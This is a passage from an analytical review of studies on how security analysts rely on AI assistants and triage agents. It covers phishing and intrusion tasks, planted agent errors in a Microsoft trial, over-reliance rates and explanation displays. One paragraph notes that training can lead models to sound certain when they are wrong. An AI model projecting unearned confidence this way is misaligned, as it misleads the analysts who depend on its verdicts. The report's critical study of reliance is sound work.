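Half of the cases were malicious. If 2% of emails were phishing, and people caught 94% of those and wrongly flagged 30% of legitimate ones, about 6% of the emails they flagged would be phishing, not 77%.

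### Did people simply copy the model?

In the phishing task, people with the assistant were more precise than people alone, and both were more precise than the model alone. Copying the model's stand-alone labels wholesale would have lowered participants' precision towards 0.60, so it cannot explain the gain. Tariq and colleagues suggest that the assistant worked as a second opinion that helped people clear legitimate emails. This is plausible because 98% of its replies pointed to specific parts of the email, such as a link or the sender's address, and a person can use that evidence while rejecting the verdict. One participant described asking for signs of phishing to collect evidence for and against.

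However, the model seems to have done better in conversation than alone. Of its 138 replies to participants, 79% were accurate, 12% were inconclusive and 9% were wrong, whereas its stand-alone scores correspond to four right answers out of six. Participants may therefore have followed better advice than those scores suggest, and some of the gain could still come from doing what the model recommended.

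About half of the participants' phishing queries asked the model for a verdict, compared with 4% of the queries that eSentire's analysts sent to GPT-4. Expertise may account for part of the difference, but the study also required participants to choose a label, and the box where they typed their questions showed "is this a phishing email?" as an example. In the intrusion task, where the data were harder to read, only one person asked for a simple classification. The others mostly asked for analyses or for unusual values in the traffic.

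Tariq and colleagues attribute part of the gain in recall on the intrusion task to GPT-4's tendency to treat activity as suspicious, but GPT-4's own scores in the table do not support this explanation. A model that treats everything as an attack should catch most attacks and raise many false alarms, but GPT-4 alone missed one of the two intrusions and raised no false alarms. Two intrusions are too few to refute the explanation, and the paper's appendix offers some support for it by listing the mistaking of rare but harmless traffic for attacks among the assistant's common failures.

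Practice could explain some of the improvement instead. Everyone had judged two samples alone before GPT-4 became available. In the phishing task, where the order varied, Tariq and colleagues found that people improved over the session in either order, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that the assistant taught people something. But the group that began alone improved too, and it is hard to separate teaching from practice without a third group that never used the assistant.

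### Confident wording

The study's best-known result is that participants were more likely to follow the model's replies about phishing when they were definitive (coefficient 1.57, p = 0.026). The researchers labelled each reply as definitive or not. "I can confidently say this is not a phishing email" counted as definitive, while a reply in which the model could not conclusively label a case did not. About half of the phishing replies were definitive.

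The coefficient comes from a logistic regression, which works with the logarithm of the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the effect is:

e^1.57 ≈ 4.8

The odds of people following the model's advice were about 4.8 times higher when its reply was definitive than when it was hedged. The increase in how often they followed it is smaller than this and depends on how often they followed hedged replies. If they followed half of the hedged replies (odds of 1 to 1), the regression would predict odds of 4.8 to 1 for definitive ones, or 83%. If they followed 80% of the hedged replies, it would predict 95%.

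The estimate is imprecise. Working back from the p-value gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 19, so the real effect could be slight or very large. The researchers also tested several other features of the conversations, which made it more likely that one of them would look important by chance.

More seriously, the study did not randomly assign how confident the model sounded. A model is likely to sound surest about obvious scams, and people are likely to agree with it about those however it phrases its answer. Tariq and colleagues conclude that people accept confident advice even when it is wrong, but only about 12 of the 138 phishing replies were wrong, which is very little evidence about confident errors.

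Other experiments varied the wording directly, which makes a causal effect more believable. In one from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 people per phrase, but the differences are very large. In a larger experiment in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with a model's help. When the model expressed uncertainty, especially in the first person, people relied less on its wrong answers and answered more accurately themselves.

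A confident tone can do harm when a model is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains why models may sound confident even then. People read plain statements as confident, and the people who rate answers during training often prefer those that sound sure, whether or not they are correct. Training can therefore teach a model to sound certain without making it more reliable.

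Tariq and colleagues also found that participants sometimes ignored correct advice because the model had phrased it cautiously. One participant in the intrusion detection task complained that GPT-4 kept saying the data "could" indicate an attack, so they had to ask more questions to get an answer. Making a model hedge everything would replace over-reliance with under-reliance. The model needs to hedge more when it is more likely to be wrong. Whether a security tool can do that with explanations and confidence displays is a separate question.

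### Counting changes of mind

The study also reports how often people changed their answers after consulting the model:

| What the person did | Phishing | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to the model's right one | 14 | 14 |
| Kept a wrong answer although the model was right | 8 | 6 |
| Switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one | 3 | 5 |
| Kept a right answer although the model was wrong | Not reported | Not reported |

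These counts are better evidence of a benefit than the F1 scores, because they compare the same person's answers to the same case. Helpful switches exceeded harmful ones by 11 in the 102 assisted email decisions and by 9 in the 48 assisted traffic decisions. Practice on earlier cases cannot explain a change of answer within a single case, though some people might have corrected themselves on a second look without help.

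The first two rows give an under-reliance rate of 36% in the phishing task (8 of 22) and 30% in the intrusion task (6 of 20).

The paper does not report how often people who were right resisted wrong advice, which von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) call correct self-reliance in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. Readers therefore cannot calculate an over-reliance rate in the same way. The 3 harmful switches in the phishing task would be a 10% over-reliance rate if participants had resisted wrong advice 27 times, and a 100% rate if they had never resisted it.

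Other figures in the paper narrow the over-reliance rate to roughly 25% or more. About 12 of the phishing replies were wrong. If those replies concerned 12 different decisions, and the person started out right every time, then people resisted wrong advice nine times and the rate was 25%. The rate would be higher if any of the replies concerned the same decision or if anyone was wrong from the start.

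The result for intrusion detection is more worrying. GPT-4 gave wrong advice in 6 of 48 sessions (13%), and people switched to follow it in 5 of them. That would put the over-reliance rate at 83% or more, assuming that all five switches followed replies the researchers had marked as wrong. With only six cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 36%. The five switches make up only 10% of all 48 decisions.

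One non-expert in the phishing task admitted that "AI convinced me to change my mind (easily)". A participant in the intrusion task described sticking with their own intuition when GPT-4 classified a sample as normal but pointed out suspicious values in it. In the questionnaire, 58% of phishing participants reported high trust in the assistant and none reported low trust. The intrusion participants were more divided, with 40% neutral, yet harmful switches made up a larger share of their decisions. This fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. People who cannot easily read the data may follow a tool even when they have doubts about it.

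The missing count of how often people override wrong advice is not hard to collect. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, and 20 of them recorded a person's own answer before showing the advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases when it came without an explanation. Researchers can also plant errors, as Bono did with professional analysts.

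Security analysts may find it harder to resist wrong advice from a model than these experiments suggest, because they often do not learn whether they were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed science, logic and probability questions with a model that always argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded them 21% of the time when they learned the correct answer after each conversation, and 48% when they did not. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the percentages would not carry over to a SOC, but the effect of feedback may well do so.

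Nearly all of this evidence comes from novices, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Analysts know more, so they more often have a correct answer of their own to keep when the model is wrong, but they also handle many more cases under more pressure. It is unclear which difference matters more.

### More uniform answers within a group

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, examined how a model affects the answers of a whole group, rather than the errors of individuals. They gave the same six security exercises to two focus groups of master's students with a background in cybersecurity. The 11 students in one group worked unaided, and the 10 in the other could use any language model.

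The model users did much better on one item, a legitimate email, which 88% of them recognised as legitimate, compared with 18% of the unaided group. (Ten people can't produce a figure of 88%, so some probably skipped the question; seven out of eight would fit.) As in the study by Tariq and colleagues, people without help were too ready to call an email phishing.

The model users also agreed more with one another when ranking six passwords and when rating security policies and possible responses to an incident. Pekaric and colleagues tend to treat this consistency as an improvement, and the model users' password rankings were also closer to the answer key. But the key is debatable near the top, where it ranks one random-looking 12-character password above another. The policy ratings had no answer key, so agreement there may show only that people had read similar advice.

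Model users did less well on two of the hard exercises. They often matched redundancy (keeping spare systems or copies) with stealthy long-term intrusions and previously unknown software flaws. Redundancy offers little protection against either and is much more useful when an attack knocks a service offline. On another item, the right answer was sharing threat intelligence, but several model users chose automated responses or deception technology. Their mistakes differed, so using a model does not always make answers uniform.

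The answers to the open questions give a more mixed picture of what a group might lose by using a model. Model users proposed broader plans, and only they mentioned reviewing an incident afterwards. Some ideas came only from the unaided group, including fingerprint login, rejecting unencrypted traffic at the email server, and showing a phishing victim's mistake to the whole office, though losing the last idea would matter little. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) describes a similar pattern in writing, where a model may improve each person's text but reduce variety across people.

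People can catch one another's errors only if they make different ones. Suppose three analysts judge a case separately and the majority decides. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Now suppose all three always follow the same model, which is right 85% of the time. Each analyst is more accurate than before, but the majority is right only 85% of the time because they all make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) makes the general point that correlated errors accumulate where independent ones would cancel out. In a SOC, a Tier 2 analyst who checks a colleague's closed case with the same assistant may get the same wrong answer.

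Pekaric and colleagues' study is only weak evidence that this happens. The students completed individual tasks, but each group took part in a shared session, and the researchers acknowledge that the group setting may have influenced the answers. A single discussion could make ten people's answers more alike even without a model. The groups also differed in average age, 31.1 years without a model and 26.6 with one, and the paper does not describe random assignment.

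### Weak evidence about resilience

Pekaric and colleagues also claim that language models may help resilient people most. They measured resilience with six statements about recovering from stress, each scored from 1 to 5, and compared the total with accuracy on the exercises. The correlation was 0.86 among model users and 0.49 in the unaided group, where it was not statistically significant. Based on these correlations, they recommend adapting security tools to a user's resilience.

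The data cannot support such a strong conclusion. Resilience scores could range from 6 to 30, but the standard deviation among the ten model users was only 0.88, so most of them probably scored within about a point of each other. Changing the answer to one statement could move a person from the bottom of the group to the middle. The two correlations also do not differ reliably. With groups of 10 and 11 people, a standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.14.

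The paper's discussion also goes further than its results. It describes a robust link among model users at every level of difficulty, but on the hard exercises their correlation was 0.26 (p = 0.48), and the unaided group had the stronger link. The authors do warn that they cannot infer causes from these correlations, and that familiarity with language models could explain some of them.

Even a reliable correlation would not show that resilient people resist bad advice, because the questionnaire was about stress, not about questioning a model's answers. The comparison between the groups also does not show how many students started with the right answer and abandoned it on a model's advice.

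## A phishing triage trial in which the agent's errors were planted

In a trial from October 2025, Bono deliberately inserted wrong verdicts to measure how often professional analysts catch an agent's mistakes, which Microsoft's other trials could not measure. The agent was Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, which uses a language model to judge emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, so this is again a vendor testing its own product.

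### Three groups and a queue of 25 emails

The 167 participants were security analysts from outside Microsoft. Fifty-eight had more than three years' experience and 44 had less than one. Each judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported. For every email, the analysts could open a folder containing a screenshot, the text and code of the message, a list of its links, pictures of the pages behind those links and cleaned copies of any attachments. They had to label each email "malicious" or "not malicious" and could not change an answer afterward.

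Bono randomly divided the analysts into three groups:

- Control (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- Aware (56 people) saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a file with its reasons. The emails that the agent called malicious came first.
- Blind (59 people) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without verdicts or reasons, and did not know that an agent had arranged them.

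The emails came from a random sample of 93, of which expert graders found 11 to be malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create errors to study. To plant a false negative, he changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and replaced the agent's reasons with those it had given for a similar genuine email. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 received the agent's reasons for clearing a real message from Microsoft 365. He also made sure that nothing in the borrowed reasons obviously contradicted the email. In total, he planted ten false negatives and five false positives.

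Borrowed reasons like these could be persuasive. One of the agent's published explanations, for a genuine newsletter, mentioned that the sender was new and the domain's reputation unknown, but discounted both points because everything else looked legitimate. An analyst with the same doubts about a phishing email might well drop them after reading a similar explanation.

Each queue contained four malicious and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts, plus one planted false negative and one planted false positive. The agent's malicious verdicts were therefore 80% correct, and its benign verdicts (those calling an email harmless) were 95% correct. Bono told the Aware group these approximate rates in advance, whereas analysts using a new tool at work may not know that it makes mistakes or how often.

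Participants earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, because a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm. Bono ranked them on combined accuracy and speed and paid the top tenth $85, while most of those who made an honest effort received $35.

This scheme rewarded copying the agent. Someone who accepted every verdict without opening an email would have finished very quickly and scored 35 of the 40 available points. The published percentages imply that Aware analysts averaged about 33 points and Control analysts about 29. Most Aware analysts evidently did more than copy, since they often disagreed with the agent, but the extra work lowered their average score. The incentive is partly realistic, because SOCs also press analysts to close cases quickly.

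### Where the 6.5-fold gain comes from

In the trial's headline result, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as Control. This assumes that the agent closes every email it judges harmless and analysts read only the rest, which Bono calls the resolve-benign protocol. Microsoft's documentation describes the same arrangement in the product, where the agent resolves alerts it considers false and leaves the ones it considers real open for an analyst.

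In the trial, however, everyone read all 25 emails. Bono calculated the protocol's effect afterwards, keeping the analysts' answers on flagged emails and using the agent's verdicts for the others. The gain depends on how common attacks are and how good the agent is:

| Share of emails that are malicious | Agent's precision and recall | Malicious emails found per minute, relative to Control |
|---|---|---|
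| 11.8% | 100% | 6.5 times |
| 11.8% | 80% | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times |

The figure of 5.0 is more realistic than 6.5, because the agent's precision and recall were close to 80% in Microsoft's own measurements on large samples. Its perfect record on the 93 emails is weak evidence, since only 11 of them were malicious. An agent that catches 80% of attacks would catch all 11 about 9% of the time.

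Most of the gain comes from skipping harmless emails. When 11.8% of reports are malicious, an analyst opens about 8.5 emails for each attack. With a perfect filter, every email she opens is an attack, so she finds more attacks per minute even if she is no better at judging them.

To estimate how much of the gain comes from this filtering, Bono applied the protocol to the answers of the Blind group, who had seen no verdicts. Filtering accounts for 83% of the 6.5-fold gain, and the agent's verdicts and reasons account for the other 17%. The paper attributes the 83% to the agent's ability to prioritise the queue, which is a little misleading because analysts under the protocol never read the benign pile, rather than reading it last.

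The measure also ignores attacks that the agent misses. Bono's formula for an analyst using the agent is, in words:

attacks found per minute = (agent's precision × share of correctly flagged attacks that the analyst confirms) / average minutes per flagged email

The 6.5-fold gain does not measure the agent's recall. An agent that flagged only half of all attacks and no harmless emails could produce the same gain as one that flagged every attack, because the analyst spends no time on attacks that are closed unseen.

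In a marketing post on Microsoft's product blog, *Security Copilot in Defender* (2026), cristinadagamah presents this rate as a count, claiming that the agent finds "6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone". That would be impossible with the trial's emails, because control analysts found about 80% of the malicious ones, so even a perfect system could find only about a quarter more.

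The gain in accuracy also needs qualifying, because part of it came from the protocol. With a perfect agent, F1 rose from 0.53 in the Control group to 0.93 in the Aware group, an increase of 77% after Bono adjusted for experience. Most of this came from precision, which rose from 0.42 to 1.00. But the protocol guaranteed a precision of 1.00, because an analyst could raise a false alarm only by confirming one of the agent's, and a perfect agent raises none. With an agent at 80%, F1 rose by 48%.

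Recall rose from 0.79 to 0.88 with the perfect agent but fell to 0.70 with the 80% agent. Adjusting for experience reduced the fall to 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.497). Bono concludes that the agent improves productivity without reducing protection.

The trial was too small to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the change in recall, calculated from the p-value, runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 8. One of the paper's research questions was whether recall would stay within a narrow band, such as 3 points either side of the manual result. The estimate is just outside that band, and most of the interval is also outside it.

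### Analysts questioned malicious verdicts more than benign ones

To see how the agent influenced people's judgement, Bono compared the Aware and Control groups on all 25 emails, including those the agent would normally have closed. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| The agent's verdict | Control | Aware | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 82% | 88% | 0.367 |
| Malicious, planted error | 52% | 46% | 0.568 |
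| Benign, correct | 65% | 86% | 0.009 |
| Benign, planted error | 83% | 54% | 0.001 |

Analysts who saw a false benign verdict missed the attack in 46% of cases, compared with 17% in the Control group. Since each person saw one planted false negative, these percentages correspond to 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52. But correct benign verdicts helped. Aware analysts correctly judged 86% of those emails harmless, compared with 65% for Control analysts. The agent's malicious verdicts made little difference, whether they were right or wrong.

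Bono cites the results for malicious verdicts, and the extra time Aware analysts spent on malicious emails, as evidence that these analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. The data are consistent with that but don't rule out some over-reliance. Aware analysts confirmed the planted false alarms 54% of the time, while Control analysts called the same emails malicious 48% of the time. With only one such email per person, the true error rate for Aware analysts could be anywhere from about 13 points lower than for Control analysts to 24 points higher.

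For the same reason, the asymmetry is less certain than the p-values in the table suggest. A significant result for one kind of verdict and a non-significant result for the other don't establish that the two differ. A rough test of the difference between the 29-point and 6-point gaps gives a p-value of about 0.07.

Other research makes the asymmetry more believable. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, experimenters had an AI label four abnormal cases as normal. Radiologists missed 2.7% of these without the AI's result and between 20.7% and 33.0% with it, depending on the condition. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that language models auditing code were also misled more easily by a tool's false assurances than by its false alarms. In the university SOC described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026),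 all seven outright disagreements were cases that the agent had drafted as malicious and the analyst closed as benign.

### Why a benign verdict might carry more weight

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, discusses two responses to an alarm system that may be separate. Researchers in this field use "compliance" for acting when an alarm sounds and "reliance", in a narrower sense than usual, for not acting when it stays silent. A sensible operator would base compliance on how often alarms are right, and reliance on how often silence is right.

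The Aware group had been told both figures, 80% and 95%, so it was reasonable for them to give more weight to benign verdicts, and their behaviour may partly reflect good calibration. But verdicts that are right 95% of the time are still wrong in one case out of 20, and in this trial the analysts could often have caught the error themselves.

The results also give some evidence that analysts could tell good verdicts from bad ones, because they were swayed more readily by correct benign verdicts than by false ones. The trial did not record what Aware analysts thought before they saw a verdict, but Bono assigned the groups at random, so the Control group gives an estimate. On the planted false negatives, 83% of analysts would have been right alone and only 54% were right with the agent, so it led at least 35% of those who would have been right to the wrong answer (29 / 83). On the correct benign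 verdicts, 35% would have been wrong alone and 14% were wrong with the agent, so it corrected at least 60% of those who would have been wrong (21 / 35).

The 35% figure is a minimum estimate of the strict over-reliance rate. Tariq and colleagues' phishing data implied a minimum of about 25% for non-experts. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but professional experience did not prevent over-reliance.

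All of these estimates are based on the assumption that the agent's verdicts caused the difference between the groups, but the order of the emails could also have caused it. Aware analysts first saw five emails that the agent had flagged, then the planted false negative somewhere among 19 harmless ones. Control analysts saw their emails in random order. After a long run of newsletters and ordinary business messages, a person may stop expecting attacks, even without an agent's reassurance.

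The Blind group's results could have shown whether the effect came from the verdicts or the order, because that group saw the same order without any verdicts. If they missed about 17% of these attacks, the verdicts would be the likely cause, but if they missed 40%, most of the effect would come from the order. Bono set out to compare Aware analysts with both other groups, but the paper's table on the planted errors has no column for the Blind group.

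The order of the emails could also help explain why Aware analysts spent 53% more time on malicious emails, which Bono interprets as a deliberate shift of attention towards dangerous emails. People usually speed up with practice, and four of the five malicious emails were at the start of the Aware group's queue, while in the Control group they could be anywhere. The Aware group also spent less time on harmless emails, which mostly came later, although that difference was not statistically significant. Again, the paper does not report the Blind group's times.

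Two other possible explanations matter less. The Aware group had fewer analysts with under a year's experience, whose recall was 8 to 9 points higher than the others', perhaps because they triage more phishing reports in their daily work. That imbalance would account for only about one point of the 29. Bono also excluded 13 people who scored below 40%, but anyone who copied every verdict from the agent would have got 23 of 25 right and so would not have been excluded.

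### How much a miss has to cost

Analysts raised fewer false alarms and missed more attacks because they deferred to benign verdicts. Whether this was better overall depends on how much harm a missed attack does compared with a false alarm. The following calculation uses Bono's percentages but is not from the paper.

Take the 20 emails in each queue that the agent called harmless, 19 of them correctly:

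| | Control | Aware | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on the 19 harmless emails | 6.65 | 2.66 | 4.0 fewer |
| Misses on the one malicious email | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.29 more |

Dividing 3.99 by 0.29 gives about 14, so seeing the agent's benign verdicts is worthwhile if a missed attack counts for less than about 14 false alarms, and harmful if it counts for more. In this trial a miss counted for only four false alarms, so the analysts' deference raised their scores. If Bono had awarded 20 points for each malicious email, the same behaviour would have lowered them.

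The threshold of 14 is imprecise. With so few planted errors, the true increase in misses could plausibly be between 13 and 46 points. That uncertainty alone means the threshold could be between about 9 and 32.

It also depends on how rare the agent's misses are. If analysts behaved the same way at other error rates, the threshold would be:

0.72 × (number of correct benign verdicts for each wrong one)

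Here 0.72 is the 21-point drop in false alarms divided by the 29-point rise in misses. The phishing example at the start of the report had 931 correct clearances and 2 wrong ones, which gives a threshold of about 340. Deferring to the agent makes more sense when it rarely misses attacks. But people tend to check a consistently accurate tool less, so analysts would probably miss a larger share of its errors than in the trial, and the threshold would be lower than the formula suggests.

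In a real SOC, a missed attack could easily cost more than 14 times as much as a false alarm, and practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) regard misses as far more expensive. Microsoft puts manual triage at up to 30 minutes per phishing alert. If a false alarm wastes half an hour and an analyst's hour costs $100, 14 false alarms cost $700. At IBM's average of $4.88 million per data breach, the average miss would cost more than that if more than about one missed phishing email in 7,000 led to a breach of average cost.

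The 4-to-1 scoring therefore probably made deference look better than it would in many organisations. This doesn't mean analysts should ignore the agent, because the calculation leaves out the time that false alarms take away from handling malicious emails.

### Should the agent close benign cases unseen?

Bono uses the analysts' deference as an argument for the resolve-benign protocol. He reasons that if analysts mostly agree with the agent's benign verdicts, having them read those emails takes time and adds little protection. He concludes that the protocol strikes "an optimal balance between productivity and protection".

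But the Aware analysts still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had supposedly cleared. Suppose the agent catches 80% of attacks, as it did in the trial's queues. Analysts confirm 88% of those, so overall recall under the protocol is:

0.80 × 0.88 ≈ 0.70

If analysts also read the emails that the agent called harmless, they catch 54% of the remaining attacks:

0.70 + 0.20 × 0.54 ≈ 0.81

Closing the benign cases unseen therefore lowers recall by about 11 points. The first figure matches one in the paper, but the second was calculated from its separate results, and the paper's tables do not agree exactly. One gives the Control group's recall as 0.79, while another implies about 0.82. The times per email are labeled "seconds" but fit the total time only if they are minutes. These discrepancies are too small to remove the gap between 0.70 and 0.81.

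The same percentages and times give a rough idea of the work involved. For 1,000 reported emails, of which 118 are malicious, and an agent with 80% precision and recall:

| | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Analysts' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent closes benign cases unseen | 83 | 35 | 13 | 5 hours |
| Analysts read everything, with verdicts | 96 | 22 | 133 | 32 hours |
| Analysts read everything, without verdicts | 97 | 21 | 312 | 39 hours |

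The best argument for the protocol is that it saves a great deal of time. Reading the benign pile with the agent's verdicts takes another 27 hours and catches 13 more attacks, or about one every two hours, but it also produces about 120 more false alarms. Participants spent only about two minutes on each email, and at that pace many managers would accept the extra work to stop a phishing attack. If careful triage took the full 30 minutes that Microsoft mentions, each extra attack would take more than 34 hours to find.

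Leaving time aside, the best arrangement again depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. For the benign pile in the trial's queues, closing cases unseen is best if a miss is less than about 5 times as bad as a false alarm. Between about 5 and 14 times, it is best for analysts to read the emails with the agent's verdicts, and above 14 times, without them. The trial's scoring treated a miss as 4 times as bad, which happens to fall in the range where the protocol of closing cases unseen is best.

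A fair comparison also has to account for the reports a team would leave unread without the agent. Microsoft claims in its marketing that up to 31% of user-reported phishing alerts go uninvestigated each week. If an unaided team catches 82% of the attacks it looks at but leaves 31% of reports unread, it catches about 57% of all attacks, assuming that attacks are equally common among the unread reports. The protocol catches 70%. On these figures, it does better than any unaided team that leaves more than about one report in seven unread.

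The real benefit of reading the benign pile may also be smaller than the planted errors suggest. Bono planted them on emails that the agent had originally judged correctly, and Control analysts caught 83% of these attacks. When an agent fails by itself, the email may be unusually well made, so people are more likely to miss it too. But some emails may fool a language model and still look suspicious to a person. Finding out which is more common would require a sample of the agent's genuine mistakes.

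Bono's argument also leaves out a third option, having analysts recheck a random sample of closed emails without seeing the verdicts. They might catch a share of the attacks in that sample closer to the Control group's 83% than the Aware group's 54%. The SOC would need to mix in some flagged emails so that analysts did not assume the whole sample was harmless.

Such checks matter more because the agent can learn from analysts. According to Microsoft's documentation, an analyst can change a verdict, explain why, and save the explanation as a lesson for later emails. Under the protocol, analysts routinely see the agent's false alarms but see its misses only if they review closed cases. Their corrections could therefore teach it to raise fewer false alarms without teaching it to miss fewer attacks. If it became more likely to clear emails, it might miss more attacks.

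Microsoft has since extended the agent beyond phishing to some identity and cloud alerts. Its documentation describes the Security Alert Triage Agent as the same agent with these additions, which were still in preview when Microsoft wrote the page. As with phishing, the agent resolves the alerts it considers false. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026) lists an Alert Triage Agent, apparently the same product, among those generally available by November.

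The trial's results may not carry over to alerts about account takeovers. An analyst can judge many phishing emails from the message itself, but deciding whether someone has taken over an account may require weeks of sign-in records. That makes a wrong benign verdict harder to catch, and a missed takeover may do more harm than a missed phishing email. The participants also used the agent for only one session, which averaged less than an hour, so the trial could not show whether months of mostly correct verdicts would make them check it less.

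## Whether explanations and confidence signals help analysts judge the tool

The analysts in Bono's phishing trial could read the agent's reasons for every verdict, and 46% of them still missed the attack it had wrongly cleared. Explanations are still a common remedy for misplaced trust. Ndichu and colleagues argue that verdicts without reasons make both over-trust and under-trust more likely. An analyst interviewed for *It is Not Yet Another Tool* wanted to see how the agent had reached its conclusion before trusting it more. The hope is that a bad verdict will come with weak reasons, doubtful sources or a low probability, and that the analyst will notice.

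Bono showed analysts the verdicts, the reasons and the agent's approximate accuracy together, so his trial does not show whether the reasons helped. A proper test would show people the same verdicts, including some wrong ones, with and without an explanation. The explanation helps people judge the tool only if it widens the gap between how often they accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Most studies of explanations in security measure something else, so the best evidence comes from other fields.

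### A calibrated model and a calibrated user

A tool's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right. Of 100 verdicts marked 80%, about 80 should be correct. If only 60 are, the tool is overconfident at that level. Engineers can often fix this without retraining the model by comparing its past scores with the correct answers and rescaling the scores.

A calibrated score can still be useless. The program in the earlier phishing example, which called every email harmless, would be perfectly calibrated if it gave each verdict 98% confidence.

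Calibration can also fail when a tool moves to a new workplace. Suppose half the alerts in a test set are attacks, and the tool correctly gives one group of them an 80% chance of being attacks, or odds of 4 to 1. In a SOC where only 2% of alerts are attacks, the same evidence gives much lower odds:

4 × (2 / 98) ≈ 0.08

That is a probability of about 7.5%. If nobody rescales the scores, the analyst still sees 80%.

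A calibrated user relies on the tool when it is likely to be right, and can do so even if its confidence scores are poor. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged which colour had the most dots, with an AI's prediction and confidence score to help them. In one version, the AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was low. Anyone who noticed this could still use the score well by trusting the low-confidence predictions more. An analyst who treats a well-calibrated model's 80% confidence score as proof will over-rely on the model.

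Even if the analyst understands the score, she does not know which 20 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. If there are two possible verdicts for each case, and she accepts a random 80% of the tool's verdicts and reverses the rest, she will be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% if she accepts them all. To do better than 80%, she needs evidence of her own. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people lacked such evidence. They struggled with the same cases in which the AI had low confidence, so their decisions did not improve.

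### Four ways of explaining an alert

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four kinds of explanation for security copilots. Rajhans is a manager at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. The 24 participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of explanation, in an order that varied between people:

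- Confidence displays showed the tool's confidence as bars and shading on a continuous scale.
- Written rationales gave an observation, the reasoning and a conclusion in two or three sentences.
- Counterfactuals described what would change the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats. Some had sliders for trying other values.
- Hybrids showed a confidence bar, with a written rationale available on request.

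Participants classified each alert as a real threat, a benign anomaly or a false positive. Two senior analysts had checked the right answers beforehand.

| | Confidence | Rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
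| Decisions reversed | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Accuracy was highest with hybrid explanations, but the difference from counterfactuals was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals took the most effort. Participants read the rationales quickly. Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted them uncritically, but gives no separate figures for novices.

The statistics look too strong for the amount of data. Each percentage for correct decisions comes from 96 judgements, and the best and worst styles differ by 17 correct decisions. Rajhans reports an F of 18.42 for accuracy, a statistic that compares the differences between styles with the remaining variation in people's scores. With four alerts per style, a person can score only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so given the reported averages, F could not exceed about 22 even if everyone's scores shifted between styles in almost the same way. With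 ordinary chance variation and alerts of about equal difficulty, F would be around 3, which is barely significant. Rajhans advises caution because the sample is small, and the high F is another reason for caution.

### Is more trust better trust?

Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation. A rise from 54.2 to 77.9 means that people trusted the tool more. The paper does not report how often the tool was right, so we cannot tell whether that was an improvement.

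A useful measure of calibration has to separate people's trust on alerts the tool gets right from their trust on alerts it gets wrong. Suppose a tool is right on 12 of 16 alerts. With one display, people's trust averages 80 on the alerts it gets right and 40 on the four it gets wrong, for an overall average of 70. With another, their trust is 80 on every alert. The second display has the higher average, but people using it cannot tell the tool's mistakes from its successes.

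The reversal rate has the same problem. Rajhans counts every time a participant changed their initial judgement after reading the explanation and calls the hybrid's 23% "justified" reversals, but does not report how many moved from a wrong answer to a right one. Tariq and colleagues separated helpful switches from harmful ones in their phishing study, and the same split would have been informative here.

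The higher accuracy suggests that helpful reversals outnumbered harmful ones. But if the tool was right more often than the participants, any display that persuaded them to follow it more would have raised accuracy, trust and reversals together, even if they also followed more of its mistakes. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether any of the four styles was better than showing the verdict alone.

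Rajhans advises designing for appropriate trust rather than as much trust as possible, for example by telling analysts that the training data did not include a certain type of device. This advice is sensible, but the experiment did not test it.

### What analysts want from an explanation

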